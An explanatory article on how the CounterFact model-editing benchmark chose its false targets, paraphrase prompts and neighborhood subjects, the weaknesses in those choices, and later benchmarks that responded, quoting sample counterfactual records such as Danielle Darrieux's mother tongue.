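# How CounterFact chose its false targets, paraphrases and neighborhood subjects, and the benchmarks that answered it

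## What CounterFact tests and what it was built from

CounterFact is a dataset of 21,919 records, each of which pairs a true fact with a false version of it. Researchers use it to test model editing (also called knowledge editing), which changes what a trained language model outputs about one fact without retraining the model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the dataset and their own editing method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and tried both on models that are small and old by present standards. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) still uses the dataset.

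### Editing a single fact

A language model takes text and gives every possible next word a probability. After "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", a model that has learned the French actress's native language will give "French" a high probability. That fact is stored somewhere in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. But facts go out of date, and retraining a large model to correct a few of them can be impractically expensive.

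*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model from 2019 that might still rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom. In the paper, a good edit makes the model answer "Boris Johnson" to the question the editor supplied (reliability) and to rewordings such as "Who is the UK PM?" (generality). It also leaves unrelated answers unchanged, such as the name of Lionel Messi's team (locality). Work on CounterFact mostly calls these properties efficacy, generalization and specificity.

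Four editing methods recur in the tests of 2022 and 2023:

- ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and Bau's group introduced with CounterFact, alters one weight matrix in one layer of the model so that the subject's internal representation calls up the new object. The alteration is "rank-one" because it is the product of a single column and a single row of numbers.
- MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.
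- MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, relies on small networks, trained in advance, that take the weight change ordinary training on the new fact would suggest and turn it into a more targeted one.
- FT-L is ordinary further training on the new fact (fine-tuning) with a cap on how far any single weight may move. The ROME paper writes it FT+L.

Testing such methods on thousands of facts requires the facts to share a format. The usual format is the fact triple (s, r, o), which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French). Wikidata, a database that anyone can edit, holds a very large number of such triples. It labels each relation with a P-number and each entity with a Q-number, so "mother tongue" is P103, French is Q150 and English is Q1860.

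A prompt template turns a triple into text for the model. It is a sentence with a gap for the subject, such as "The mother tongue of {} is". The template belongs to the relation, so the same one works for every subject that Wikidata lists under P103. An edit also needs a true object, written o^c, and a false target, written o*, which is the wrong object that the edit tries to make the model give. In Darrieux's record, the true object is French and the false target is English.

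### What the older test missed

Before CounterFact, the standard test for model editing was zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) originally built it, in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, to train programs to extract facts from text, including kinds of fact absent from the training data. They took relations from Wikidata and paid crowd workers to write questions for each one, with a gap for the subject. After checking, 1,192 question templates for 120 relations remained, and filling the gaps produced more than 30 million examples.

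Researchers on model editing then adapted these questions, which required new answers to insert. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021), the first paper to use zsRE this way, took every answer found by a search through the model's likely outputs, except the top one. Mitchell and colleagues sampled theirs from the highest-ranked predictions of BART, another language model. Both methods produce plausible answers, but they also make the test easier because the new answer is already fairly probable. Peter Hase and co-authors argued in 2021 that standard benchmarks therefore underestimate the difficulty of editing, and Meng and colleagues cite this criticism as a reason for building CounterFact.

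In the version of zsRE that Meng and colleagues ran, the answers to insert were true. One edit, for example, was meant to make the model say that the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, entered service in 1958. A model may already give a true answer before the edit, so giving it afterward doesn't show that the edit worked. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in their main experiments, gave the requested answer to 22.2 percent of the questions before any editing. A false answer largely removes that doubt. If a model places the Louvre in Rome, the edit is the obvious explanation. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) also uses a false example to illustrate side effects for this reason.

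The more serious weakness was the test for damage. Each zsRE record includes one unrelated question, which Mitchell and colleagues drew at random from the rest of the dataset. In the Panzer 58 record, for example, that question is about when the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike by Aboriginal workers in Australia, ended. Specificity on zsRE is the share of these unrelated questions that the edited model answers correctly. Unedited GPT-2 XL scored 24.2 percent, and the seven editors that Meng and colleagues compared scored between 23.2 and 24.9 percent.

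Meng and colleagues concluded from this narrow spread that the measure was insensitive, not that all seven editors were harmless. The random questions are drawn from an enormous range of facts, whereas an edit is most likely to affect subjects close to the one it changed. Changing a tank's date of service, for example, is unlikely to alter the model's answer about a strike in Australia. The model also got about three in four questions wrong before any edit, so on most of the test it had no correct answer to lose.

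Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues illustrate the alternative with an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball. They would then ask the model what sport Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson play. If the edit has in effect taught the model to say "baseball" after any basketball player's name, the model will get these questions wrong, but it would probably still answer a question about a randomly chosen historical event correctly.

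### ParaRel, the source of the facts and templates

Meng and Bau's group started with facts from ParaRel. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel to test whether a language model gives the same answer when a question is reworded. A model that completes "Homeland premiered on" with one television network and "Homeland originally aired on" with another is inconsistent, whichever answer is right.

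ParaRel's facts come from T-REx, a large collection that matches database triples with the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles. Its relations come from LAMA, a 2019 test of factual knowledge that draws on Wikidata and had 41 relations with one template each. Elazar and colleagues dropped three that were poorly defined or had entities that were too mixed, leaving 38. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) describes ParaRel as a layer of equivalent prompts on top of LAMA.

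They wrote the templates in four steps:

1. They took LAMA's single template for each relation as the base.
2. They added rewordings from LPAQA, an automatically generated collection, and kept only the ones that really were paraphrases.
3. They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact, and extracted further templates from those sentences by hand.
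4. They wrote more templates themselves. Two additional experts then went through the whole set, correcting templates and discarding any they could not agree on.

The result was 328 templates, with 2 to 20 per relation and an average of 8.63. Elazar and colleagues checked their quality by showing graduate students 156 pairs of sentences meant to be paraphrases and 61 pairs that were not. The students agreed with the intended label for 95.5 percent of the paraphrase pairs and 98.3 percent of the others. For their experiments, the researchers kept only facts whose object was a single token (a whole word or word piece) in the vocabulary of every model they tested, which left 26,813 facts.

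Seven of ParaRel's 38 relations allow several correct objects for one subject. Greece, for example, borders both Albania and Bulgaria. A triple for such a relation records one true answer without ruling out others, and the same is true of some CounterFact edits, such as one that changes Lyon's twin city from Beirut to Manila. Models also answered ParaRel's reworded prompts inconsistently before anyone edited them. The best model in the 2021 study, a large version of BERT, gave matching answers to only 61.1 percent of template pairs, even though the researchers had restricted its choice to plausible objects. A failure on a reworded prompt after an edit may therefore reflect the model's earlier inconsistency as well as a shallow edit.

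### The parts of a record

Each CounterFact record starts from one ParaRel entry and keeps that entry's index number. Meng and colleagues drew the false target from the objects that ParaRel lists under the same relation, took the paraphrases from ParaRel's templates, and queried Wikidata for related subjects. Darrieux's record, case 0, is the first in the dataset and has the following parts.

| Part | Contents in Darrieux's record | Purpose |
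|---|---|---|
| Requested rewrite | Subject, relation, prompt template, true object (French), false target (English) | Defines the edit and tests efficacy |
| Paraphrase prompts | Two other ways of asking for her mother tongue | Test generalization |
| Neighborhood prompts | Ten prompts about other native speakers of French | Test specificity |
| Attribute prompts | Prompts about native speakers of English | Play no part in the three main scores |
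| Generation prompts | Openings about Darrieux for the model to continue | Test longer passages of text |

CounterFact differs from zsRE mainly in its neighborhood prompts. A neighborhood subject is a different subject with the same true object under the same relation, so when an edit changes the answer for Darrieux from French to English, the correct answer to all ten neighborhood prompts is still French.

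Generation prompts approach the fact indirectly, for example through the language people speak where Darrieux comes from. Meng and colleagues compare the resulting text with Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new property, and call the overlap in vocabulary "consistency". They also measure how repetitive the text is, since a damaged model tends to produce the same word over and over.

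The dataset as a whole has this composition:

| Item | Total | Per relation | Per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 21,919 | 645 | 1 |
| Subjects | 20,391 | 624 | 1 |
| Objects | 749 | 60 | 1 |
| Counterfactual statements | 21,595 | 635 | 1 |
| Paraphrase prompts | 42,876 | 1,262 | 2 |
| Neighborhood prompts | 82,650 | 2,441 | 10 |
| Generation prompts | 62,346 | 1,841 | 3 |

The table does not list the number of relations, but 21,919 records at an average of 645 per relation implies about 34, slightly fewer than ParaRel's 38. The records are not spread evenly across relations. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues found 27 relations with at least 300 records each.

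The totals evidently count distinct items. Ten neighborhood prompts for each of 21,919 records would come to 219,190, but the dataset has 82,650, so each prompt appears in between two and three records on average. Some subjects also recur, and a few records pair the same subject and relation with different new objects. These records conflict only if a researcher applies the edits together, rather than applying one, measuring it and restoring the model before the next. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues removed the conflicting records before testing MEMIT on thousands of simultaneous edits.

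Published scores often cover only part of the dataset. Meng and colleagues used 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for the larger GPT-J, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports results on the first 2,000.

### The three main scores

All three scores compare the probability that the edited model assigns to the false target, P(o*), with the probability it assigns to the true object, P(o^c).

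- The efficacy score is the share of records for which P(o*) > P(o^c) on the prompt that defined the edit.
- The paraphrase score is the share of paraphrase prompts for which P(o*) > P(o^c).
- The neighborhood score is the share of neighborhood prompts for which P(o^c) > P(o*).

The third score reverses the inequality because the neighbors' facts have not changed. Meng and colleagues also report the average size of each gap in probability, and they combine the three scores by taking their harmonic mean, which a single low value pulls down sharply. For example, a version of MEND that they trained on CounterFact scored 100.0 for efficacy and 97.0 for paraphrases on GPT-2 XL, but only 5.5 for neighborhood prompts. The ordinary average of those scores is 67.5, and the harmonic mean is 14.9.

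The neighborhood score reveals damage that zsRE did not show. Fine-tuning without the cap on weight changes lowered GPT-2 XL's specificity on zsRE by one point, from 24.2 to 23.2, but lowered its neighborhood score on CounterFact from 78.1 to 40.4. With ROME, the neighborhood score was 75.4.

Each score should be compared with the unedited model's score, which is neither 0 nor 100. Unedited GPT-2 XL prefers the wrong object on about 22 percent of neighborhood prompts, so an editor that did no damage would score about 78. The model's efficacy score before editing is 22.2, which means it already considers the false target more likely than the true object in 22.2 percent of records.

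## Drawing the false target from the same relation

Meng and colleagues drew each false target at random from the answers to the same relation. To find a wrong mother tongue for Danielle Darrieux, they drew from the mother tongues of other people in ParaRel and got English. The draw affects how hard an edit is, because some wrong answers have a much higher probability than others before the edit. In some records, the resulting statement isn't false.

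### The draw and its weights

According to the dataset appendix, Meng and colleagues started from a true triple (s, r, o^c) and took the false target o* from "a weighted sample of all ParaRel tuples" with relation r. The pool therefore contains every ParaRel fact with that relation, whatever its subject. They do not give the weights. David Bau's lab hosts the project's data files, which include the finished datasets and some files for scoring generated text, but neither the weights nor a script for building the dataset.

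The most natural reading is that an object's chance of being drawn depends on how often it occurs. Picking a fact uniformly at random from the pool and taking its object has this effect, since an object that appears in 60 facts is 12 times as likely to be drawn as one that appears in five. The table below shows an example with invented frequencies for a pool of 100 facts about mother tongues.

| Language | Facts in the pool (invented) | Chance of being the false target for a French speaker | Chance of being the false target for a Tamil speaker |
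|---|---|---|---|
| French | 60 | excluded | 63.2% |
| Russian | 15 | 37.5% | 15.8% |
| English | 10 | 25.0% | 10.5% |
| Dutch | 10 | 25.0% | 10.5% |
| Tamil | 5 | 12.5% | excluded |

The draw excludes the true object, so each column divides 100 percent among the other four languages. If all four were equally likely, every figure would be 25 percent. When the draw is weighted by frequency, a Tamil speaker gets French as the false target almost two times in three, and a French speaker gets Russian three times as often as Tamil.

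The records suggest weighting of this kind. Nine of the first hundred concern a person's mother tongue, and their false targets are Russian (three times) and English, French and Dutch (twice each). If each target were drawn with equal chances from a pool of just 20 languages, nine draws would yield four or fewer different languages only about 0.2 percent of the time. Nine records are too few to establish the exact formula, but they make an equal-chance draw unlikely.

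### Why the target comes from the same relation

Drawing the false target from the same relation usually gives an answer of the right type. If it were drawn from all of ParaRel, an edit might claim that Darrieux's mother tongue is Microsoft. A model could give that sentence a low probability just because the sentence calls for a language, even if the model had stored nothing about Darrieux. When the true and false targets are both languages, this raises both probabilities, so the comparison between them depends more on what the model has learned about the subject.

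Meng and colleagues also wanted to avoid targets that the model already considered likely. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) had pointed out this weakness in earlier tests and measured its effect with an editor trained on zsRE. The editor succeeded on 97.41 percent of questions when changing an answer to one of the model's own alternatives, and on 94.46 percent when changing a wrong answer to the correct one. On reworded questions, the figures were 97.03 and 94.45 percent. Accuracy on other questions fell by almost the same amount in both tasks, 0.30 and 0.24 points. The gap of about three points in success rate is statistically clear but modest, and it comes from one editor and one small model.

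Their remedy was to test editors on correcting a model's mistakes, which is also what most users would want an editor for. CounterFact instead inserts mistakes. Before the edit, a false answer is less likely than a true one to be the model's first choice, but it can still have a high probability. A model that has never learned a person's mother tongue may well guess a common language, and common languages are the usual targets because CounterFact weights its choice by frequency.

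### How unlikely the targets are before an edit

Meng and colleagues say their false statements start with lower scores than the true ones. This holds on average, but their measurements of unedited models show many exceptions.

| Unedited model | Parameters | Records in which the false target is already more probable | Average lead of the true object, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 25.0% | 3.3 |
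| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 23.9% | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 22.2% | 4.8 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 16.3% | 7.2 |

In the test set of 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL, about 1,665 edits (22.2 percent) would count as successful if the editor did nothing. The share is smaller for larger models, presumably because they have learned more of the facts.

The true object's average lead over the false one is also small, at 4.8 percentage points across CounterFact. By comparison, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0 percent in a separate sample of 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly. The small lead suggests that in many CounterFact records the model gave the true object little probability before any edit. Adding a falsehood where the model had no firm answer may be easier than overturning a fact it has learned well.

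The unedited model's score matters most when judging weak editors. Knowledge Neurons, a method that alters a handful of a model's internal units, had an efficacy score of 28.7 on GPT-2 XL, only 6.5 points above the unedited model. The unedited score matters little for ROME, which scored 99.9, because ROME also succeeded on nearly all the records where the true object had been more probable before the edit.

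Later researchers have mostly kept the comparison. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) describes inserting these falsehoods as harder but the scoring as more lenient, since the false target only has to become more probable than the true object. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses the same rule.

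*Propagation and Pitfalls* (2024), which tests whether models can reason from edited facts, has a stricter rule that takes the starting point into account. It is based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a piece of text. Let Δ be the perplexity of the false statements minus the perplexity of the true ones, so that a negative Δ means the model favors the falsehood. An edit succeeds only if

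Δ after the edit < min(Δ before the edit, 0).

If Δ is +5 before the edit, any negative value afterward counts as success. If Δ is already −3, the edit has to push it below −3, so an editor that does nothing always fails. Under a rule like this, such an editor would no longer get credit for the 22.2 percent of CounterFact records in which GPT-2 XL already preferred the false target.

### Targets that are true, ambiguous or of the wrong type

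Meng and colleagues say in their introduction that the false statements "would not have been observed in pretraining". Several of CounterFact's first hundred records don't fit this description.

- Andreas Ivanschitz is an Austrian soccer player, and the edit changes his sport from "soccer" to "football". The Wikidata entry behind the false target is American football, but the model sees only the word, which is what most of the world calls the game he played.
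- Ennio Antonelli's title changes from cardinal to bishop. He was archbishop of Florence as well as a cardinal, so he held both titles.
- Emilio Lussu, an Italian politician, changes from speaking Italian to speaking French. He spent years of exile in Paris and very probably spoke both.

The problems in Antonelli's and Lussu's records have the same cause. A person can hold several titles and speak several languages, but a ParaRel triple records only one. The published procedure does not check the drawn object against the subject's other correct answers, so any of them can become the "false" target. Another of the hundred records changes an official language of Canada's Northwest Territories from English to Tamil. Tamil is false, but the draw could have picked French, which is also an official language there.

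In such relations, even a false target may not contradict the true object. Meng and colleagues edited a model to say that Tirana's twin city is Shanghai, then showed volunteers text it generated. Given a prompt about the language people speak in the twin city, the edited model wrote a passage about China, which all three raters judged the most consistent with the edit. But cities often have several twins. A model that added Shanghai and kept Tirana's existing twin would be consistent, but it would fail the efficacy test if the old twin remained more probable. The score treats every edit as a replacement, although in relations like this one the new statement reads more naturally as an addition.

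Three doubtful targets in a hundred records is a rough count, and checking every record against Wikidata might find more, but it is far below 22.2 percent. Supposedly false targets that are actually true therefore probably explain only a small part of the preference GPT-2 XL showed before editing. Most of it more likely comes from missing knowledge combined with common targets.

Ambiguous words cause a different problem. In record 1178, Frank Jakobsen plays "pastoral". The object in Wikidata is the genre of pastoral music, but the prompt ("What does Frank Jakobsen play? They play") doesn't indicate this. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL, the model wrote about Jakobsen's "pastoral pastoral novels" and the landscapes of Northern Europe. The edited GPT-J described him grazing livestock in meadows. Fine-tuning also led GPT-2 XL to write about scenery and GPT-J to repeat the word "pastoral" many times.

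Meng and colleagues present this as a difficult case and blame the ambiguity. The efficacy score only measures whether "pastoral" has become more probable than the true object, so an edit that makes the model describe a musician as a shepherd still passes. The longer generated passages are a better guide here, since their vocabulary shows which meaning the model has adopted.

The draw doesn't always preserve the type of answer either. The physicist Lee DuBridge's area of work changes from physics to "diplomat", which is a job, not a field. Eli Maor's recorded origin changes from Israel to Portsmouth, so a city replaces a country. These mismatches occur because one relation in the source data can hold several kinds of object.

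False targets drawn from the same relation vary widely in plausibility. The manufacturer relation includes carmakers, software companies and aircraft builders, so one record has Honda making the Porsche 911 and another has Microsoft making the Ferrari F40. In the membership relation, one record moves the San Marino Football Federation from FIFA, world soccer's governing body, to Hamas. In 13 of the first hundred records, the true object is also part of the subject's name, as with Ferrari F40, IBM Connections and BBC One. A model can answer those prompts correctly by repeating a word from the prompt, so an edit has to make the false target more probable than that word. All these records count equally in the average, although they require very different changes.

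### A small stock of answers

CounterFact has only 749 distinct objects, about one for every 29 records. If the draw favors common objects, the most common ones serve as targets in far more than 29 records each.

When a researcher applies one edit, measures it and restores the model, repeating false targets mainly reduces variety. A thousand edits toward a few dozen popular languages provide less evidence about editing in general than a thousand edits toward a thousand different answers. They provide almost no evidence about edits toward rare names, which may be harder for a model to produce.

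Repeated targets matter more when many edits are made together. If hundreds of edits make "French" the answer to questions about someone's mother tongue, an editor can satisfy many of them by making "French" more probable after any such question. *K-Edit* (2025) uses MultiCounterFact, a version of the dataset without the conflicting records, but removing those records does not spread the targets more evenly. Detecting this shortcut requires testing the edited model on people whose mother tongue should not have changed.

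### Choosing a target by its probability

Researchers can measure the probabilities of false answers first, instead of drawing one from the relation and hoping it is unlikely. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (Monea, Peyrard and colleagues, 2023) did this for Fakepedia, a collection of passages that describe false facts. The paper studied whether a model answers from the text in its prompt or from what it learned in training, and did not deal with editing. Separating the two sources required facts that the model had clearly learned and false answers that it would not give unprompted.

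They built a set of false triples, which they call counterfactual ParaRel, in three steps:

1. They started with 27,610 ParaRel facts and kept only templates in which the object comes at the end.
2. They kept the facts for which GPT-2 XL ranked the true object first among all possible next words. This left 5,327 facts, or about 19 percent.
3. For each fact, they took candidate objects from the same Wikidata category and chose the four to which GPT-2 XL gave the lowest probabilities. The result was 21,308 false triples.

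By construction, GPT-2 XL never prefers one of these false targets before any edit, so the figure corresponding to CounterFact's 22.2 percent is zero. The second step also suggests how many of ParaRel's facts the model could not reliably recall. CounterFact's published procedure has no such filter, so the dataset probably includes many of these facts.

The selection carried over fairly well to other models. When Monea and colleagues had nine models choose between the true and false objects without a passage, the models picked the true one between 94.4 and 100 percent of the time for the main set of passages.

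This method discards four facts in five and keeps the ones GPT-2 XL predicts best, so results on them may not apply to obscure subjects. Always taking the least likely candidates may also favor rare or odd objects. A low probability doesn't show that a statement is false, although it makes the method less likely to pick a well-known second correct answer as the false target.

Other datasets use a language model to choose the false target, or offer more than one. *Knowledge Graph Tuning* (2024) introduced *CounterFactExtension*, which adds 27,737 samples. GPT-4 supplied their false targets, and people checked each one. In the first record, Alan Turing's field changes from logic to mechanical engineering, a mistake someone might make. The checking could catch true or ambiguous targets that a random draw would let through, but it doesn't control how probable the target is in the model under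 test. The dataset *relation counterfact* gives each fact two false answers and labels one of them "distant". For the French television host Michel Denisot, the false answers are English and Spanish, with Spanish labeled as distant. Such pairs would let a researcher compare a nearer target with a more remote one for the same subject.

There is little direct evidence on how a target's plausibility affects editing. The comparison by Hase and colleagues comes closest, but it compares plausible alternatives with correct answers, not with absurd falsehoods. Monea and colleagues' results provide some indirect evidence for in-context editing, which places the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. When a passage contradicted a well-known fact and the prompt didn't explicitly say to rely on the passage, Mistral 7B gave the passage's answer 90 percent of the time and GPT-4 Turbo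 1 percent. These 2023 models differed greatly, but the experiment used only very unlikely targets, so it doesn't show how much implausibility reduced the rate at which either model gave the passage's answer.

### Invented falsehoods and real updates

An arbitrary falsehood also doesn't determine what else should change. Meng and colleagues give the example of an edit that places Liberty Island in Scotland. After ROME made this edit, GPT-2 XL generated text that included Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings. They count this as a success because the model connected the new location with a fact it had learned about Scotland. But the edit doesn't correspond to any real event, so a reader could imagine either that the island moved or that Scotland acquired territory in New York Harbor, and the Statue of Liberty's location depends on which.

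The choice of target can also affect how the edited model describes the subject's other properties. After a ROME edit changed the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game in one passage as a standard for Microsoft Office. After fine-tuning, the model described it as a Windows 8 application. Meng and colleagues call this "essence drift", and they found that GPT-J better retained the fact that *Sonic Drift 2* is a game. If the draw had produced Nintendo instead, the model would have been much less likely to describe the game as office software. Some of the damage therefore depends on the target's associations as well as on the editor.

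Real changes usually come with more context than invented ones. When a country gets a new prime minister, the previous one leaves office, the new one is normally a politician already, and news reports describe what follows. *AKEW* (2024) adds a set of such updates, built from Wikidata, to edits taken from CounterFact and MQuAKE. One of its CounterFact examples changes the maker of the iPhone 5 from Apple to Iveco, an Italian truck manufacturer. The benchmark also needed passages of ordinary text describing each invented fact. ChatGPT wrote them, but they required checking because it might decline to describe a seriously wrong statement, such as one placing the United Kingdom in Asia.

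RippleEdits and MQuAKE, two benchmarks from 2023, likewise draw some of their false targets from the same relation, but they also include real updates. A model trained after a real change may already know the new answer, so these updates have to be replaced as models are retrained. Invented updates, such as changing the maker of the Ferrari F40 to Microsoft, mostly avoid this problem because they are unlikely to come true.

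## Choosing the paraphrases

For each CounterFact edit, Meng and colleagues put the subject s into every ParaRel template for the relation r to produce a set of prompts, P(s, r). They sample one prompt, p*, to make the edit, then two of the remaining prompts to test whether the edit holds when the wording changes. This procedure dates from the first version of the ROME paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022).

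The test prompts therefore always differ from the edit prompt, but sometimes only slightly. For the film *The Icelandic Dream*, the edit prompt is "The original language of The Icelandic Dream was", and one of the tests replaces "was" with "is". For the soccer player Andreas Ivanschitz, the edit prompt is "Andreas Ivanschitz professionally plays the sport", and one of the tests is "Andreas Ivanschitz, the". Both tests count equally in the paraphrase score.

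### Plain rewordings and added sentences

Two published sample records show different kinds of paraphrase.

| Record | Use | Prompt | Text placed before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazi University (Ankara to Glasgow) | Edit | The headquarters of Gazi University is in | None |
| | Test | The headquarter of Gazi University is located in | None |
| | Test | Gazi University is headquartered in | None |
| Danielle Darrieux (French to English) | Edit | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | None |
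| | Test | Danielle Darrieux, a native | Shayna does this and Yossel goes still and dies. |
| | Test | Danielle Darrieux spoke the language | An album was recorded for Capitol Nashville but never released. |

The paraphrases in the Gazi University record, from the ROME paper, only reword the statement. In the Darrieux record, which Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues reproduce, each paraphrase also has an unrelated sentence before it. All 38 paraphrases in the first 19 records of the released dataset have some extra text in front of them.

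The extra text probably comes from Wikipedia, and a program seems to have split it into sentences. One piece includes the formatting label "Category:Furniture", and another is missing its number ("The population density was ."). A third is just "Camp No.", apparently because the program treated the period in an abbreviation as the end of a sentence.

Meng and colleagues don't explain these additions. Their appendix describes sampling from the templates and mentions no other text. The CounterFact section of their code repository, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, contains only the words "Details coming soon!" They come closest to giving a reason on the project page, where they define generalization as robustness to "changes in wording and context".

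It is also unclear when they added the text. The Bau Lab directory shows that the dataset file was last changed on May 21, 2022, so the sentences were there by then. Unedited GPT-2 XL has a paraphrase score of 24.7 in both the paper's first version, from February 2022, and its final version, and the scores for the two fine-tuning methods didn't change either. Adding a sentence to every prompt would almost certainly have changed at least one of these figures, so the experiments probably used the same prompts throughout, unless Meng and colleagues reused the old results. The matching scores don't show whether those prompts included the extra sentences.

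A paraphrase with an added sentence tests wording and distracting context together. Suppose an edited model still assigns "French" the higher probability when the sentence about Shayna and Yossel comes before "Danielle Darrieux, a native". Either the new wording or the added sentence could have caused the failure. Separating the two would require testing the original edit prompt with the added sentence and the paraphrase without it. The record includes neither prompt, although a researcher could easily construct both.

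The added text isn't always neutral, either. One edit changes the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden, and one of its tests puts "Houston, Tex: Anson Jones Press." before a prompt about where the university is. This could make a place in Texas more probable. The paraphrase score wouldn't directly reflect that, because it compares only Sweden with Spain.

*Context Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) tests edits with deliberately chosen context. Its benchmark, CHED, uses Wikidata to find entities connected to the original subject and object, then puts sentences mentioning them before the edit prompt. For example, the question "Who's in charge of developing the iPhone?" comes before "Tim Cook, who works for". If an edit has given Cook a new employer, mentioning the iPhone can make the model less likely to name that employer. The paper found that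 words closely related to the original fact tend to receive disproportionate attention inside the model. CounterFact's random sentences probably interfere less, so a high paraphrase score is weak evidence that an edit will hold in a conversation about the same subject.

### What the scores separated in 2022

On GPT-2 XL, ROME had a paraphrase score of 96.4, plain fine-tuning 87.9 and FT-L 48.7. All three had efficacy scores above 99 on the edit prompt, so that score hardly distinguished them.

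FT-L shows why the paraphrase test is useful. It made the false target more probable than the true object on 99.1 percent of edit prompts, but on fewer than half of the paraphrases. The false target's average lead also fell, from 91.5 percentage points on the edit prompts to 28.9 on the paraphrases. Plain fine-tuning scored higher on the paraphrases, but its average lead still fell from 98.8 points to 46.6.

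Before any editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false target a higher probability than the true one on 22.2 percent of edit prompts and 24.7 percent of paraphrases, so the change in wording (and in context, if the tests included the added sentences) made little difference on average. FT-L's drop of about 50 points from edit prompts to paraphrases therefore mostly reflects how closely its edits were tied to the edit prompt.

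Meng and colleagues describe this as the difference between "saying" a fact and "knowing" it. They tested this on 350 records by comparing ROME with an edit to the model's late attention weights, which help carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. The attention edit often got the model to recite the new statement, but almost always failed on paraphrases. For instance, after an attention edit placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model completed a direct statement with "Rome", but called the tower a symbol of France when the prompt asked what it is. Given the same question, the model edited with ROME called it the symbol of Rome.

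There is more reason to be cautious about ROME's lead over plain fine-tuning. In the paper's first version, ROME's paraphrase score was 88.6, almost the same as fine-tuning's 87.9. Meng and colleagues then revised the method. Both versions average the subject's internal representation over short random texts placed before its name, but the final version also puts random texts before the edit prompt while searching for the change that produces the new answer. Fine-tuning uses only the bare prompt.

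The final version of ROME computed its edits using random texts, much like the unrelated sentences that began the test prompts. The revision also moved the edit to a different layer, so the rise from 88.6 to 96.4 can't be credited to the random texts alone. There is some evidence that they help, though. When Meng and colleagues left them out of the averaging step, ROME's combined score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

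An edit can also get a high paraphrase score because it changes the model's answers about other subjects too, as happened with the version of MEND trained on CounterFact. An edit that makes "English" more probable after any question about a mother tongue will pass both of Darrieux's paraphrases.

### What rewording a template leaves untested

Every paraphrase uses the same name for the subject. Danielle Darrieux, for example, is never called "the actress who starred in *The Earrings of Madame de…*". This matters for ROME because it uses the model's representation of the last token of the subject's name to locate its edit. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that "Cheese" and "Fromage" need separate edits. It also reports that the new fact mostly failed to appear when a prompt described an edited subject, such as The Rock, without the name used in the edit. These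 were informal trials on a few examples, but CounterFact's paraphrases could not have revealed the problem. RippleEdits later added tests with aliases.

The prompts also run in only one direction, from subject to object. After the Gazi University edit, no paraphrase prompts the model for a university headquartered in Glasgow. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits are directional. In their example, changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its output about Seattle's iconic landmark, so altering both takes two edits. An editor that changes only the forward direction can still get a perfect paraphrase score. But reversed prompts would be hard to score for many CounterFact relations because they can have many correct answers, such as the universities in Glasgow or the native speakers of English.

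Some templates are fragments that don't make clear what kind of object should follow. "Danielle Darrieux, a native" could continue with "English", but "of Bordeaux", her birthplace, would be at least as natural. The score depends only on whether "English" is more probable than "French", even if both are unlikely. Fragments can also serve as edit prompts. The edit prompt for changing the musician Toko Yasuda's instrument from guitar to piano is "Toko Yasuda, the", while the test prompts refer more clearly to the instrument she plays. An editor may fail on those test prompts because the edit prompt didn't convey the fact.

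CounterFact's paraphrases don't require inference. The Gazi University prompts are about where its headquarters are, but not which country they are in. In the first version of the paper, Meng and colleagues illustrate a paraphrase with "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to", which requires a step from the tower's location to a travel destination. The sampling procedure doesn't produce prompts like this, because ParaRel's templates are different ways of stating the same relation. MQuAKE tests inferences over longer chains of facts.

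### Generation prompts and reference texts

Meng and colleagues partly address the last of these limits with generation prompts, which approach the edited fact indirectly. They wrote these prompts by hand for each relation. The Gazi University record has three, which lead the model to describe what surrounds the headquarters, name restaurants nearby and explain how to get there.

To continue these prompts in line with the edit, the model has to combine the university's new location with what it has learned about Glasgow. Some prompts in other records are less demanding. One of Darrieux's, "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is", barely differs from the edit prompt. Another is "Danielle Darrieux was born in", but the edit doesn't determine her birthplace, since a native speaker of English can be born anywhere.

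According to the appendix, each record gets ten generation prompts, but the table of the dataset's contents lists three. The table evidently leaves out repeats. The Gazi University record has ten entries, in which the three prompts above appear three, four and three times. The model picks each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different passages, and Meng and colleagues wanted to give each prompt several chances to produce something relevant.

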